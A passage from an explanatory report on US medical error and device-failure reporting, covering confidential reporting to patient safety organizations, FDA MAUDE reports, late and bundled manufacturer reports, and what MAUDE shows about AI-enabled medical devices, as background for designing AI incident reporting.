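# Medical error and device failure reporting as models for AI incident reporting

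## How "To Err Is Human" led to confidential reporting of medical errors

Incident reporting means writing down what went wrong, or nearly did, and sending the account to someone who can act on it or learn from it. The United States has two long-running systems for this in medicine. Doctors, nurses and hospitals report errors voluntarily and in confidence under a 2005 federal law. Manufacturers must report device failures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices both before and after they go on sale. Governments now writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) incidents face choices that were settled in medicine long ago, above all whether to require reports and whether to publish them.

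An adverse event is harm to a patient associated with medical care or a medical product, whether or not anyone was at fault. *To Err Is Human* (2000), the Institute of Medicine book that led to the confidential reporting system, gives the example of a patient who reacts badly to an antibiotic. The reaction is an adverse event even if the patient had no known allergies, but it was caused by an error if the allergy was in the chart and the prescriber didn't look. A near miss is an error or failure that could have caused harm but did not.

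The gap between the events that happen and the events that people report, called underreporting, can be very wide. The Institute of Medicine cited a study of 36,653 hospital patients in which researchers identified 731 adverse drug events, most of them by having a computer search for warning signs such as high drug levels in the blood or an order for an antidote. Physicians, pharmacists and nurses had reported 92. Waiting for staff to send in reports is called passive surveillance, while searching for events, as the researchers did with the computer, is called active surveillance.

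Reports on their own also cannot give a rate, which requires a denominator such as the number of patients treated or the number of times people used a product. In Australia, 324 general practitioners voluntarily reported 805 incidents between late 1993 and mid-1995. The incidents showed what kinds of error occur in general practice, but not how common they were, because nobody knew how many patients had been at risk.

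### The death toll and the argument over it

The Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, released "To Err Is Human" in 1999. News coverage focused on its estimate that medical errors in hospitals killed at least 44,000 Americans a year and perhaps as many as 98,000. Even the lower figure exceeded annual deaths from motor vehicle accidents.

The range came from two studies of hospital records. In New York, researchers reviewed the records of more than 30,000 discharges from 51 hospitals in 1984, looking for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by treatment. They found them in 3.7 percent of hospitalisations. Of these events, 58 percent were attributable to error and 13.6 percent ended in death. A study of 15,000 discharges in Colorado and Utah in 1992 found adverse events in 2.9 percent of hospitalisations. Of these events, 53 percent were preventable and 6.6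 percent were fatal.

The committee scaled these results up to the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997. The upper figure is easy to rebuild:

33.6 million × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58 ≈ 98,000

Applying the same steps to the Colorado and Utah numbers gives about 34,000 deaths, well short of the published 44,000. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (Sox and Woloshin, 2000) went back to the underlying studies and also could not establish how the committee had reached its lower bound. It confirmed the rate of adverse events, but objected that the original studies had never defined "preventable" and that nobody had formally tested how reliably reviewers judged it.

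A team led by Rodney Hayward of the Veterans Administration then had doctors judge deaths directly. They examined 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals and rated 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable. But reviewers disagreed about the same cases, and the team also asked how many of the patients would have lived another three months with better care. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* gave Hayward's national estimate as 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. APSF (2001), a reply in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, defended the original figures. It pointed out that 6 percent is close to the 8 percent from New York, and suggested that some of Hayward's reviewers may have wanted to find less error.

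The dispute is mostly about how to count very sick patients who might have died soon anyway. Later reviews of hospital deaths have mostly put the preventable share below 5 percent, so 44,000 is not a reliable minimum. The rate of harm is better established. Roughly one admission in thirty led to an injury that prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge, which was reason enough to ask how hospitals might learn from their mistakes.

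### Two channels, kept apart

A reporting system can hold hospitals to account or gather information that makes care safer. The Institute of Medicine committee saw no conflict between these aims in principle, but judged them "difficult to satisfy simultaneously" in practice and wanted a separate system for each.

For accountability, *To Err Is Human* proposed a nationwide mandatory system for reporting deaths and serious harm. State governments would collect the reports in a standard format, starting with hospitals, and the results would be public. The report compared this to air crashes, which a federal board investigates. It argued that people have a right to know about unsafe conditions, and that hospitals' requests for confidentiality seemed "inappropriate in this context".

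*To Err Is Human* recommended voluntary reporting of near misses and minor harm so that others could learn from them. Many of these reports would come from frontline staff, who would face no penalties for reporting, and the law would protect the reports from use in lawsuits. Most errors do little or no damage, but they can expose the same weakness that later kills someone. The threat of a lawsuit gives staff a reason not to report these events, which nobody else would otherwise hear about.

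The committee decided against making all reporting mandatory partly because of cost. Reports are useful only if someone analyses them and follows them up. At least a third of states already had mandatory systems, but few of them pooled their data or looked for trends, largely because they lacked money and staff. The number of reports was also a poor measure of safety. Colorado's system received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 a decade later, while New York's was receiving about 20,000 a year. Differences that large reflect how people report far more than how often patients are harmed.

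The committee also thought serious events suited a mandatory system because they are "easy to identify and hard to conceal". Later measurements cast doubt on that assumption.

*To Err Is Human* considered smaller, specialised voluntary systems more practical, so it did not recommend a single national one modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the confidential scheme for American aviation. Health care might generate more reports than one office could handle, and an analyst who understands medication errors may know nothing about surgical equipment.

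### The path of one report

Congress adopted half of the plan in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created a protected channel for voluntary reporting. It did not create a nationwide mandatory system for serious medical harm, although device failures were subject to separate mandatory reporting to the FDA. States could keep their existing reporting systems or build new ones. In November 2014, 26 states and the District of Columbia had one, according to *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), guidance on the law from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

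Suppose a nurse discovers that a patient has received a double dose of a blood thinner and is bleeding. The nurse calls for help and records the bleeding in the patient's chart. Later in the shift, the nurse uses the hospital's incident reporting system to describe what happened, how it affected the patient and why it happened, if anyone knows.

The hospital can then bring this account into its patient safety evaluation system, the Act's name for the process of collecting and analysing information the hospital intends to send to a patient safety organization (PSO). A PSO is a body that HHS lists to receive and analyse confidential error reports from care providers. It may be a private company or a public body, but not an insurer or regulator, and it gets no federal money for the work.

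A report that the hospital prepares for a PSO and sends to it becomes patient safety work product. With limited exceptions, nobody can subpoena it or obtain it in discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. Under HHS's 2008 rule, the protection starts earlier, when the hospital documents that it has collected the information inside its evaluation system. Otherwise hospitals would have rushed to send everything to a PSO to protect it. The PSO's own analyses and the hospital's deliberations within the evaluation system are also patient safety work product.

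Next the PSO pools the report with others. A single hospital may see a particular mix-up only once in ten years, too rarely to notice a pattern, but a PSO that serves dozens of hospitals may see enough cases to notice one. Pooling requires everyone to describe events in the same way, so the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the part of HHS that runs the programme, publishes standard definitions and forms called the Common Formats. These cover the event, its effect on the patient and the factors that contributed to it, and they can also be used to report near misses. The PSO sends advice back to its hospitals. It can also forward the data to a national network of databases, where a contractor removes identifying details before AHRQ publishes statistics.

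### What stays open to the courts

The Act protects the new documents created for reporting, but not the underlying facts. The patient's chart, billing records and discharge records are never work product, and a nurse who saw the bleeding can still testify about it. A hospital also cannot use work product to satisfy any other law. If the state requires a report on the overdose, the hospital must write it from separate, unprotected records, and the same applies to reports to the FDA. HHS says the aim is to encourage the creation of information that would not otherwise exist, without hiding what plaintiffs and regulators could already obtain. A court can therefore obtain an infusion pump's maintenance log, but may not be able to obtain an analysis of the pump's failure that the hospital wrote solely for its PSO.

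That word "solely" has caused much litigation, because hospitals often use one document for several purposes. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court refused to protect incident reports that the state constitution entitles patients to see. A Pennsylvania appeals court went further in 2020. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, it denied protection to both an event report and an analysis of the event's causes, although the hospital had kept both in a system meant for its PSO and had sent the PSO the analysis.

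Hospitals did better in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Tara Loux, a doctor BayCare had dismissed after surgical errors, sued for employment discrimination and asked for internal files on colleagues who had also erred but kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to produce the files, partly because the hospital used them for internal review as well as for its PSO. The appeals court found no "sole purpose" test in the statute. The idea came from a chart in HHS's 2016 guidance, which is not law. BayCare's case was stronger because staff wrote the reports Florida requires in a separate state portal and kept the copies outside the protected database. The trial judge then reconsidered and held the files privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

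State courts can still read the Act more narrowly. A cautious hospital lawyer will therefore advise keeping two sets of records, and a busy hospital may decide the second set is not worth the effort.

### Most harm never reaches the form

All of this assumes that the nurse files a report. Usually nobody does.

The best evidence comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), the department's internal watchdog. Its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started with patients rather than incident reports. It randomly sampled 780 people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the medical records, and physicians read the suspicious ones. They identified 302 harm events, some lasting and some temporary. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether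 their incident reporting systems had captured each event. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14 percent.

Every hospital that replied had a reporting system, but staff were no more likely to report serious harm than minor harm. They had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported events included the deaths of four patients who bled to death after receiving blood thinners.

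Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 harms from catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train people to report it, while an infection develops over days and looks like part of being ill. Hospital administrators told HHS OIG that in 62 percent of all events staff had probably not seen anything reportable, for instance because there was no visible error or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 percent were events that staff normally report but this time did not, which the administrators attributed to lack of time and to each person assuming that someone else would report it.

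That list does not include fear of blame, perhaps because administrators supplied the reasons about two years after the events, and a manager is poorly placed to know what a nurse was afraid of. But fear cannot explain why someone who saw nothing to report stayed silent, and a legal privilege would not lead that person to report. If staff had filed every report in the 25 percent group, hospitals would have captured 38 percent of events. Capturing the rest would have required a clearer idea of what counts as harm, or a search of the records.

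The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Reviewers had found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients, and in 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. Hospitals had captured 94 of those events, about 35 percent, according to HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They had failed to capture 49 percent, and for another 16 percent the answer was unclear, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025).

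The 14 and 35 percent figures are not directly comparable because the two studies measured different things. The 2012 study measured whether incident reporting systems had caught events, although some hospitals supported their answers with infection logs and similar records. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, also counted events caught by any other surveillance system, so an event could qualify without anyone filing an incident report. Hospitals in the later study also had to look back about five years. TechTarget reported the new result as an improvement, but the inspector general's own summary, on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page, says only that hospitals "may have improved".

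The reasons for missing events had hardly changed. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that staff did not regard 46 percent of the missed events as harm, describing them as known complications or side effects. For another 20 percent, staff could not separate the harm from the patient's illness (Periop Leader, 2025).

Legal requirements did not close the reporting gap either. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, and HHS OIG found that they had reported 5. The sample is tiny, but it does not support the idea that a legal duty is enough by itself.

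### The PSO programme in 2026

Fear matters more at the next stage, when a hospital decides what to share. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) reported that more than half of acute care hospitals worked with a PSO, and nearly all of those considered the relationship valuable. However, uncertainty over the legal protections was a problem for about a quarter of them.

Six years later, that uncertainty remained. PSOs and outside experts interviewed for HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) said that mistrust of the privilege still discouraged some providers from reporting, and that some hospitals avoided PSOs altogether. Others feared that HHS would punish them for events they reported to the national database. Patient advocates, however, suspected some hospitals of reporting events to a PSO just to keep them from families. The inspector general did not establish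 whether this happens.

The national pool of data has suffered most. HHS listed 108 PSOs in 2023, and 44 of those that answered a survey worked with hospitals. Only 3 of the 44 had sent data to the national network in 2022. The network received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO told the inspector general that it alone collects 500,000 a year. AHRQ cannot order PSOs to contribute, and many have no good reason to. Translating their data into the Common Formats costs money, and they get back mostly broad trends. Of five PSOs that investigators interviewed, four had modified the formats and one did not use them.

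Individual PSOs have published improvements at their member hospitals, but HHS OIG found little research on whether the programme as a whole has made patients safer. OIG's own reviews found that 27 percent of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008 and 25 percent in 2018. These rates are far above New York's 3.7 percent because they include temporary harm and come from a mostly elderly group. The rate of harm barely fell between the two reviews, though two measurements are too few to tell what effect PSOs had.

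In March 2025 HHS announced that it would merge AHRQ, the agency that oversees PSOs, with the department's planning and evaluation office to form a new Office of Strategy. The merger was still incomplete that September, when the inspector general made four recommendations on PSOs to AHRQ, which accepted them all. The reorganisation does not amend the 2005 Act, so PSOs and the privilege continue in law. The effort to get hospitals to notice more harm is less secure. The inspector general's recommendation that AHRQ help create a shared definition of patient harm was still open in 2026, with the next update due in February 2027. A companion recommendation, that hospital inspectors give priority to the existing Medicare rule on tracking harm, had closed in November 2025 without anyone carrying it out.

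## How a device failure reaches the FDA, and where reports are lost

Suppose the patient in the earlier example received a double dose of blood thinner because an infusion pump ran too fast. The hospital can still send its analysis to a PSO in confidence, but a federal rule also requires a report of the pump's failure. A medical device report (MDR) is a report to the FDA of a death, serious injury or malfunction that may involve a device. The FDA publishes these reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

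Manufacturers have had to report device problems to the FDA since 1984. Hospitals had no such duty and rarely reported, according to *Medical Device Reporting*, a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An earlier GAO audit, *Medical Devices* (1986), had found that hospitals knew about most device problems. In a study of 10 hospitals that GAO cited in *Medical Devices: The Public Health at Risk*, the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the problems. Congress then passed the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which required hospitals and nursing homes to report too.

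### Who must report what

The duties depend on who is reporting and how much harm occurred. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives them as follows:

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days for urgent hazards |
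| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, on the same condition | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

If the patient on the blood thinner dies, the hospital must tell both the FDA and the pump's manufacturer. If the patient survives a life-threatening bleed, the hospital only has to tell the manufacturer at the time. The FDA learns of it from the manufacturer's report, or from the annual summary of deaths and serious injuries that the hospital must send the FDA by 1 January. If the nurse notices the speed and stops the pump in time, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone outside. The hospital, doctors and patients can still report the near miss through MedWatch, the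 FDA's safety reporting programme. Doctors' offices don't have to report anything.

*Medical Device Reporting* (2021), part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines its terms broadly. A malfunction is any failure to meet the device's specifications, which include every claim on the label, or to perform as intended. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A device can "contribute" to an injury through poor design, confusing labelling or user error. If a nurse mistypes a dose on a badly designed keypad, the medical error may therefore also be a reportable device event.

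The manufacturer's 30 days begin when any employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The five-day deadline applies when the company must act to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health", or when the FDA has asked in writing for fast reports. A company can discover such a hazard from a trend across many complaints as well as from a single event. It must also investigate each event, ask the hospital for missing details and send a supplement if it learns more later, according to the June 2026 text of the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*

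One exception leaves much to the company's judgement. Nobody has to report an event if a person qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a physician, nurse or biomedical engineer, would reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to it. The company must keep its reasons on file for FDA inspectors, but the public can't see them.

Filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, and the company may deny that it is one. The 2005 Act gives hospitals stronger protection by keeping their analyses secret. MAUDE lists the manufacturer's name, the device's brand, a description of the event, the company's own comments and codes for what went wrong. Before publication, the FDA removes trade secrets, patients' identifying details, the names of people who reported voluntarily and the hospital's identity.

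The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, and the device records listed in its *MDR Data Files* rose from 862,910 for 2015 to 2,888,001 for 2025. Some of those records describe the same event, because MAUDE keeps a separate record for each source. If a hospital, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same pump failure, MAUDE will hold three records.

### Before the manufacturer hears

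Many device failures never reach the FDA. The inspector general's studies showed that hospital staff often do not recognise harm as something to report. When a device causes the harm, someone must also suspect the equipment. If a patient on a blood thinner bleeds, staff may attribute the bleeding to sensitivity to the drug and not think to check the pump that delivered it.

*Post-marketing surveillance in the published medical and grey literature*, a systematic review of devices used to open blocked heart arteries, lists four reasons for underreporting: being unable to link an event to a specific device, not knowing that a reporting system exists, having no duty to use it, and worrying about liability. The list appears in a passage on future research, with no indication there of how much each reason contributes.

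The FDA requires medium- and high-risk devices to carry a unique device identifier, a code for the exact model, on their labels. The code should make it easier to link a problem to a device, but *Study calls for proactive surveillance of device AEs* (Schneider, 2020) reported that hospitals have struggled to get the codes into electronic health records. Without the code, a hospital that suspects a device failure months later may know that the patient was on a pump but not which model.

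Staff who suspect a device is at fault often don't report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45 percent had encountered an adverse event related to a device, while about 17 percent had ever reported one. The two figures come from overlapping but different sets of surveys, not limited to the United States, and results varied widely from survey to survey. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of surveys.

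The 1990 law did less to close this gap than Congress had hoped. In 1997 GAO found that hospitals and other facilities had sent far fewer reports than the FDA expected, and that many were incomplete. GAO partly blamed the FDA, which had been slow to issue its final rule and had not regularly explained the requirements to hospitals. The FDA was also struggling to handle the reports it did receive. It dealt with deaths and serious injuries first and left almost 50,000 malfunction reports waiting for nearly two years, even though a warning is most useful when, as in those reports, the fault has not yet killed anyone.

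Manufacturers now send more than 95 percent of reports (Schneider 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*), so the FDA depends heavily on companies to report failures of their own products. Madris Tomes, a former FDA analyst, has argued that physicians should have to report faulty devices directly to the agency, with a copy to the manufacturer. Tomes sells software for analysing device reports and so has a commercial interest in better data, but the argument is sound because the FDA would hear about failures sooner, and from someone who saw the patient. The agency would still need the manufacturer to examine the device.

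### Late reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined how often manufacturers met the 30-day deadline. It analysed more than 4.4 million initial reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. The reports covered 13,587 deaths, about 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025).

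Manufacturers sent 71 percent of the reports on time and 13.6 percent late. Most of the late reports, 9.1 percent of the total, arrived more than 180 days after the company learned of the event. Another 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates. News stories that put the problem at nearly a third of reports added these to the late ones, although some may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, about 16 percent were late.

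Reports were late more often for riskier devices, where a delay could do more harm. For class III devices, the highest-risk category, 22.4 percent of reports were late, compared with 6.9 percent for class I, the lowest, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025).

Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8 percent of late reports, and MedTech Dive reported that 13 devices accounted for more than half. Late reports tended to arrive in large batches. For one glucose monitor, every late report arrived in the month the device was recalled. This pattern looks more like a few companies going back through old files when something prompts them to than like many people missing individual deadlines.

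Becton Dickinson, one of the companies with late reports, said its reports came from a retrospective review of 2 million service records and not from delayed handling of customer complaints, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). Such a review would explain why the reports came in batches, but the company may still have missed the deadline. The 30 days start when any employee has the relevant information, and a technician who repaired a device years earlier may already have had it.

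Everhart and colleagues recommended more active enforcement. So few companies were responsible for so many of the late reports that the FDA could make a large difference by pursuing a handful of them. But it would need to take care not to punish companies for reviewing their old service records, because that would discourage others from doing the same. A company that did such a review would have more late reports in MAUDE than one that never did.

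### Bundled and misclassified reports

From 1997 to June 2019, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme let manufacturers with an exemption send quarterly spreadsheets of well-understood problems instead of a separate report for each event. This saved work for both the manufacturers and the FDA, which would learn little from reading thousands of individual reports of the same known fault.

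The public could not see the reports filed through this programme. KFF Health News obtained FDA records showing that companies had used it to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone. Surgeons who searched MAUDE for problems with a device would have found none of these. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released its files, which contain over 6 million events, according to the FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting Data Files*. The files remain separate from MAUDE, so a search of the main database still misses them.

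Laird (2016) described a *Star Tribune* investigation which found that the FDA had also accepted late reports covering hundreds of thousands of incidents, sometimes years after the events, under a "retrospective summary reporting program" that kept the details out of view.

Bulk reporting continued after 2019. Since August 2018, eligible manufacturers have been allowed to send quarterly summaries of malfunctions under a newer voluntary programme, and the FDA can still grant individual exemptions. These summaries appear in MAUDE, with a field for the number of events each one covers. Anyone who counts rows without reading that field will count a summary of 500 malfunctions as one event.

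The field is sometimes wrong. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), an article for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes a study of summary reports in *The BMJ*. The study found that some summaries covered several events but listed only one, which left about 12,000 adverse events uncounted. It also found that manufacturers had come to rely more on summary reports, under exemptions that the FDA had never made public.

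The 12,000 missing events are a small error compared with more than two million reports a year, though they could matter a great deal for a single device. The lack of detail is more damaging. In 57 percent of the summary reports, the manufacturer used a code meaning it had found no problem with the device or its use. In 38 percent, it entered "insufficient information" as the device problem. Bundling makes sense for well-understood faults, but in these reports the manufacturers did not identify the fault.

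Companies can also put a report in the wrong category. They often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive's account of the Everhart study, though not every such case is a mistake. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a report mentioning a death counts as a death report only if the reporter believes the device was or may have been a factor. Searching for reports marked "death" will therefore miss some relevant cases, and searching the text for the word will turn up some unrelated ones, so researchers have to read the descriptions to tell them apart.

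### Why reports cannot give a rate

The FDA warns against using MAUDE to calculate how often a device fails, to track changes over time or to compare one device with another. The number of reports depends on three quantities multiplied together:

reports = number of uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

MAUDE contains only the result. An invented example shows how misleading that can be.

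| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Share reported | one half | one tenth |
| Reports in the database | 50 | 10 |
| Reports per 1,000 uses | 0.5 | 1 |
| Actual failures per 1,000 uses | 1 | 10 |

B fails ten times as often per use as A, yet A has five times as many reports. Dividing reports by uses correctly shows that B is worse, but only by a factor of two, because its users report so few of its failures. If they reported even fewer, say one in fifty, A would look worse even after this adjustment.

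Researchers can sometimes find a denominator elsewhere. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a 2025 analysis of MAUDE reports about a gel spacer, used the manufacturer's yearly US sales figures. With these figures, researchers can calculate reports per unit sold, but not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported. They also have to rely on data from the company whose product they are studying.

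Changes in the number of reports over time are also hard to interpret. A sudden jump could mean that a device has started to fail more often, that a recall was in the news, or that the manufacturer has just finished going through its old service records.

### What the reports are good for

The reports are still useful because they can warn of a problem without showing how often it occurs. A few detailed descriptions of the same pump running too fast are reason enough to inspect it.

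In a study that Schneider described in 2020, Noam Tau and Daniel Shepshelovich of Tel Aviv University examined 93 safety communications the FDA issued about devices between 2011 and 2019. Direct reports from patients, health professionals or manufacturers prompted 44 of them, more than any other source. The FDA's own work, including inspections and studies it had ordered, prompted 32. Reports mattered most for problems that carried a risk of death, mainly with defibrillators and operating room equipment.

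This is good evidence that reports lead to warnings, but it doesn't show how many hazards the system missed, because the study started from warnings the FDA had already issued. The warnings were also slow. For medium- and high-risk devices, the median time from authorisation to a safety communication was 10 years, although some of those faults may have appeared only after years of use.

### The move to a new database

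In 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace seven databases that together cost about $37 million a year to run, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*. AEMS began with drugs, vaccines and cosmetics. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, said devices would be added by the end of May.

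The FDA appears to have missed that date. In late July its device data page still said that MAUDE's contents "will become available" in AEMS during 2026. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), dated 18 August, still used the old database. It is unclear whether the move has happened since then.

A new platform could fix some of the losses. It could reject reports without a valid date, which would deal with the 15.5 percent that Everhart and colleagues could not classify. It could also flag summaries that list only one event, group reports of the same failure, and publish more often than MAUDE's monthly updates. The old summary files could be made searchable alongside the other reports. Morgan Lewis noted that the FDA is already dropping some of the codes that manufacturers use in electronic reports, but fewer codes will not help if companies keep choosing the ones that mean "unknown".

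Software cannot report a failure that a nurse did not notice or a hospital did not connect to a device. It also cannot make a manufacturer search its service records sooner, and the FDA decides whether companies may report in bulk. Finding the missing denominator would require data from outside the reporting system. Tau and Shepshelovich proposed collecting these data automatically from health records, patient registries and insurance claims, and an editorial published with the Everhart study called for the same kind of active surveillance. Both proposals depend on hospitals recording which device each patient received, even when nothing went wrong.

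## What MAUDE shows and misses about AI-enabled devices

An AI-enabled device is an FDA-authorised medical device that contains a machine-learning function, meaning software that learned its task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number at about 1,450, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology. Their manufacturers report failures under the same rule as manufacturers of infusion pumps.

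Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to a set of 823 AI-enabled devices. Manufacturers and others had filed 857 of these reports (91 percent) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and 2 as deaths. The total is very small for 14 years, given that MAUDE now gains millions of records a year.

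### Two products and many blank fields

Two products account for 63 percent of the reports. A bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes grown from patient samples has 319 reports, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which the company sells directly to consumers, has 275.

Most reports about the laboratory system describe a misidentified microbe, often because of gaps in the library of known profiles it compares samples to. Such a mistake can be life-threatening, but it is rarely clear from the reports how serious it was. Many of the glucose monitor reports involve problems caused by the user, such as a customer who had used an expired cartridge of test strips. Babic and colleagues caution that neither product is necessarily worse than its competitors, since these two manufacturers may report problems more diligently.

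The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI. The 98 percent figure is inconsistent with the paper's own counts, in which the four product types with the most reports have 776, or 82 percent. Four devices belong to at most four product types, so they cannot account for more than 82 percent. Reports about AI-enabled devices are heavily concentrated in a few product types, but the paper does not establish that they are more concentrated than reports about other devices.

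Many of the reports lack basic information:

| Field left blank or marked "no information" | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 65 percent is calculated from the paper's counts, 610 of 943 reports, although its text gives 73 percent. Location is missing from nearly all MAUDE reports, so that gap has little to do with AI, but it matters more for AI because a model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients. Manufacturers cannot always get missing information afterwards. In one report, DarioHealth noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

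### What went wrong in the reported cases

Both deaths in the data involve the glucose monitor, but nobody blamed it for either one. In November 2018 a woman called the company to report that her husband, a customer, had died, and his death later turned out to be unrelated to the device. In February 2019 a man reported his wife's death and mentioned her many other health problems. Neither report appears to belong in the death category as the FDA defines it.

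A third case is harder to classify. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow Analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a further scan showed that the first result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues think "injury" is the wrong label for this event, but the reporting rule also covers user error, so the company was probably right to file it. MAUDE's shortcoming is that its event categories do not distinguish an algorithm's mistakes from those of people working with it.

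The number of reports is also a poor guide to how dangerous a device is. MAUDE has only two reports on the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients' heart rates and alarms remotely. In both, the system failed to send an emergency alert to the people who should have received it. Nobody was seriously harmed, but the same failure could kill someone.

Few of the reports concern algorithms. Babic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 266 reports, filed between 2015 and October 2021, about 25 devices confirmed to use machine learning. In 82 percent of the reports, the device had trouble capturing data, mostly because of mechanical faults such as a scanner arm that moved unexpectedly. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports. Algorithm errors were the main problem in 25 reports.

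Only 18 of those 266 reports (7 percent) involved user errors, but 10 of the 18 described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about device problems. Reports of user errors were therefore about four times as likely to describe harm. The reporting rule probably explains part of the difference. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, while a user error that hurt nobody will often go unreported.

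Reuters reached a similar result with a larger set of reports. It found at least 1,401 reports about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI-enabled devices, according to Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. At least 115 of those reports, about 8 percent, mentioned problems with software or algorithms. The true share involving AI problems could be lower, because ordinary software also fails, or higher, because the person filing a report may not know that an algorithm was involved.

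### A surgical system before and after AI

The same Reuters investigation, published in February 2026, examined the TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the device's first three years or so on the market. Since the change, the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. At least 10 patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025 (Aaj News, *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports*, 2026).

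MAUDE reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. Nobody has confirmed the reports. The number of operations is also unknown, so the rise could reflect heavier use of the system. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, said the reports show only that TruDi was in use during the operations, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to injuries. Patients who are suing allege that Acclarent lowered its safety standards.

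A ninefold rise is a good reason for the FDA to investigate, but it cannot establish who is right. Establishing that would require the system's logs from each operation, a comparison of where the software showed the surgeon's instrument with where it actually was, and a count of all the operations that went well.

### Failures that no single patient reveals

With TruDi, someone noticed that an operation had gone wrong, but Babic and colleagues' main argument is about failures that nobody treating an individual patient could notice.

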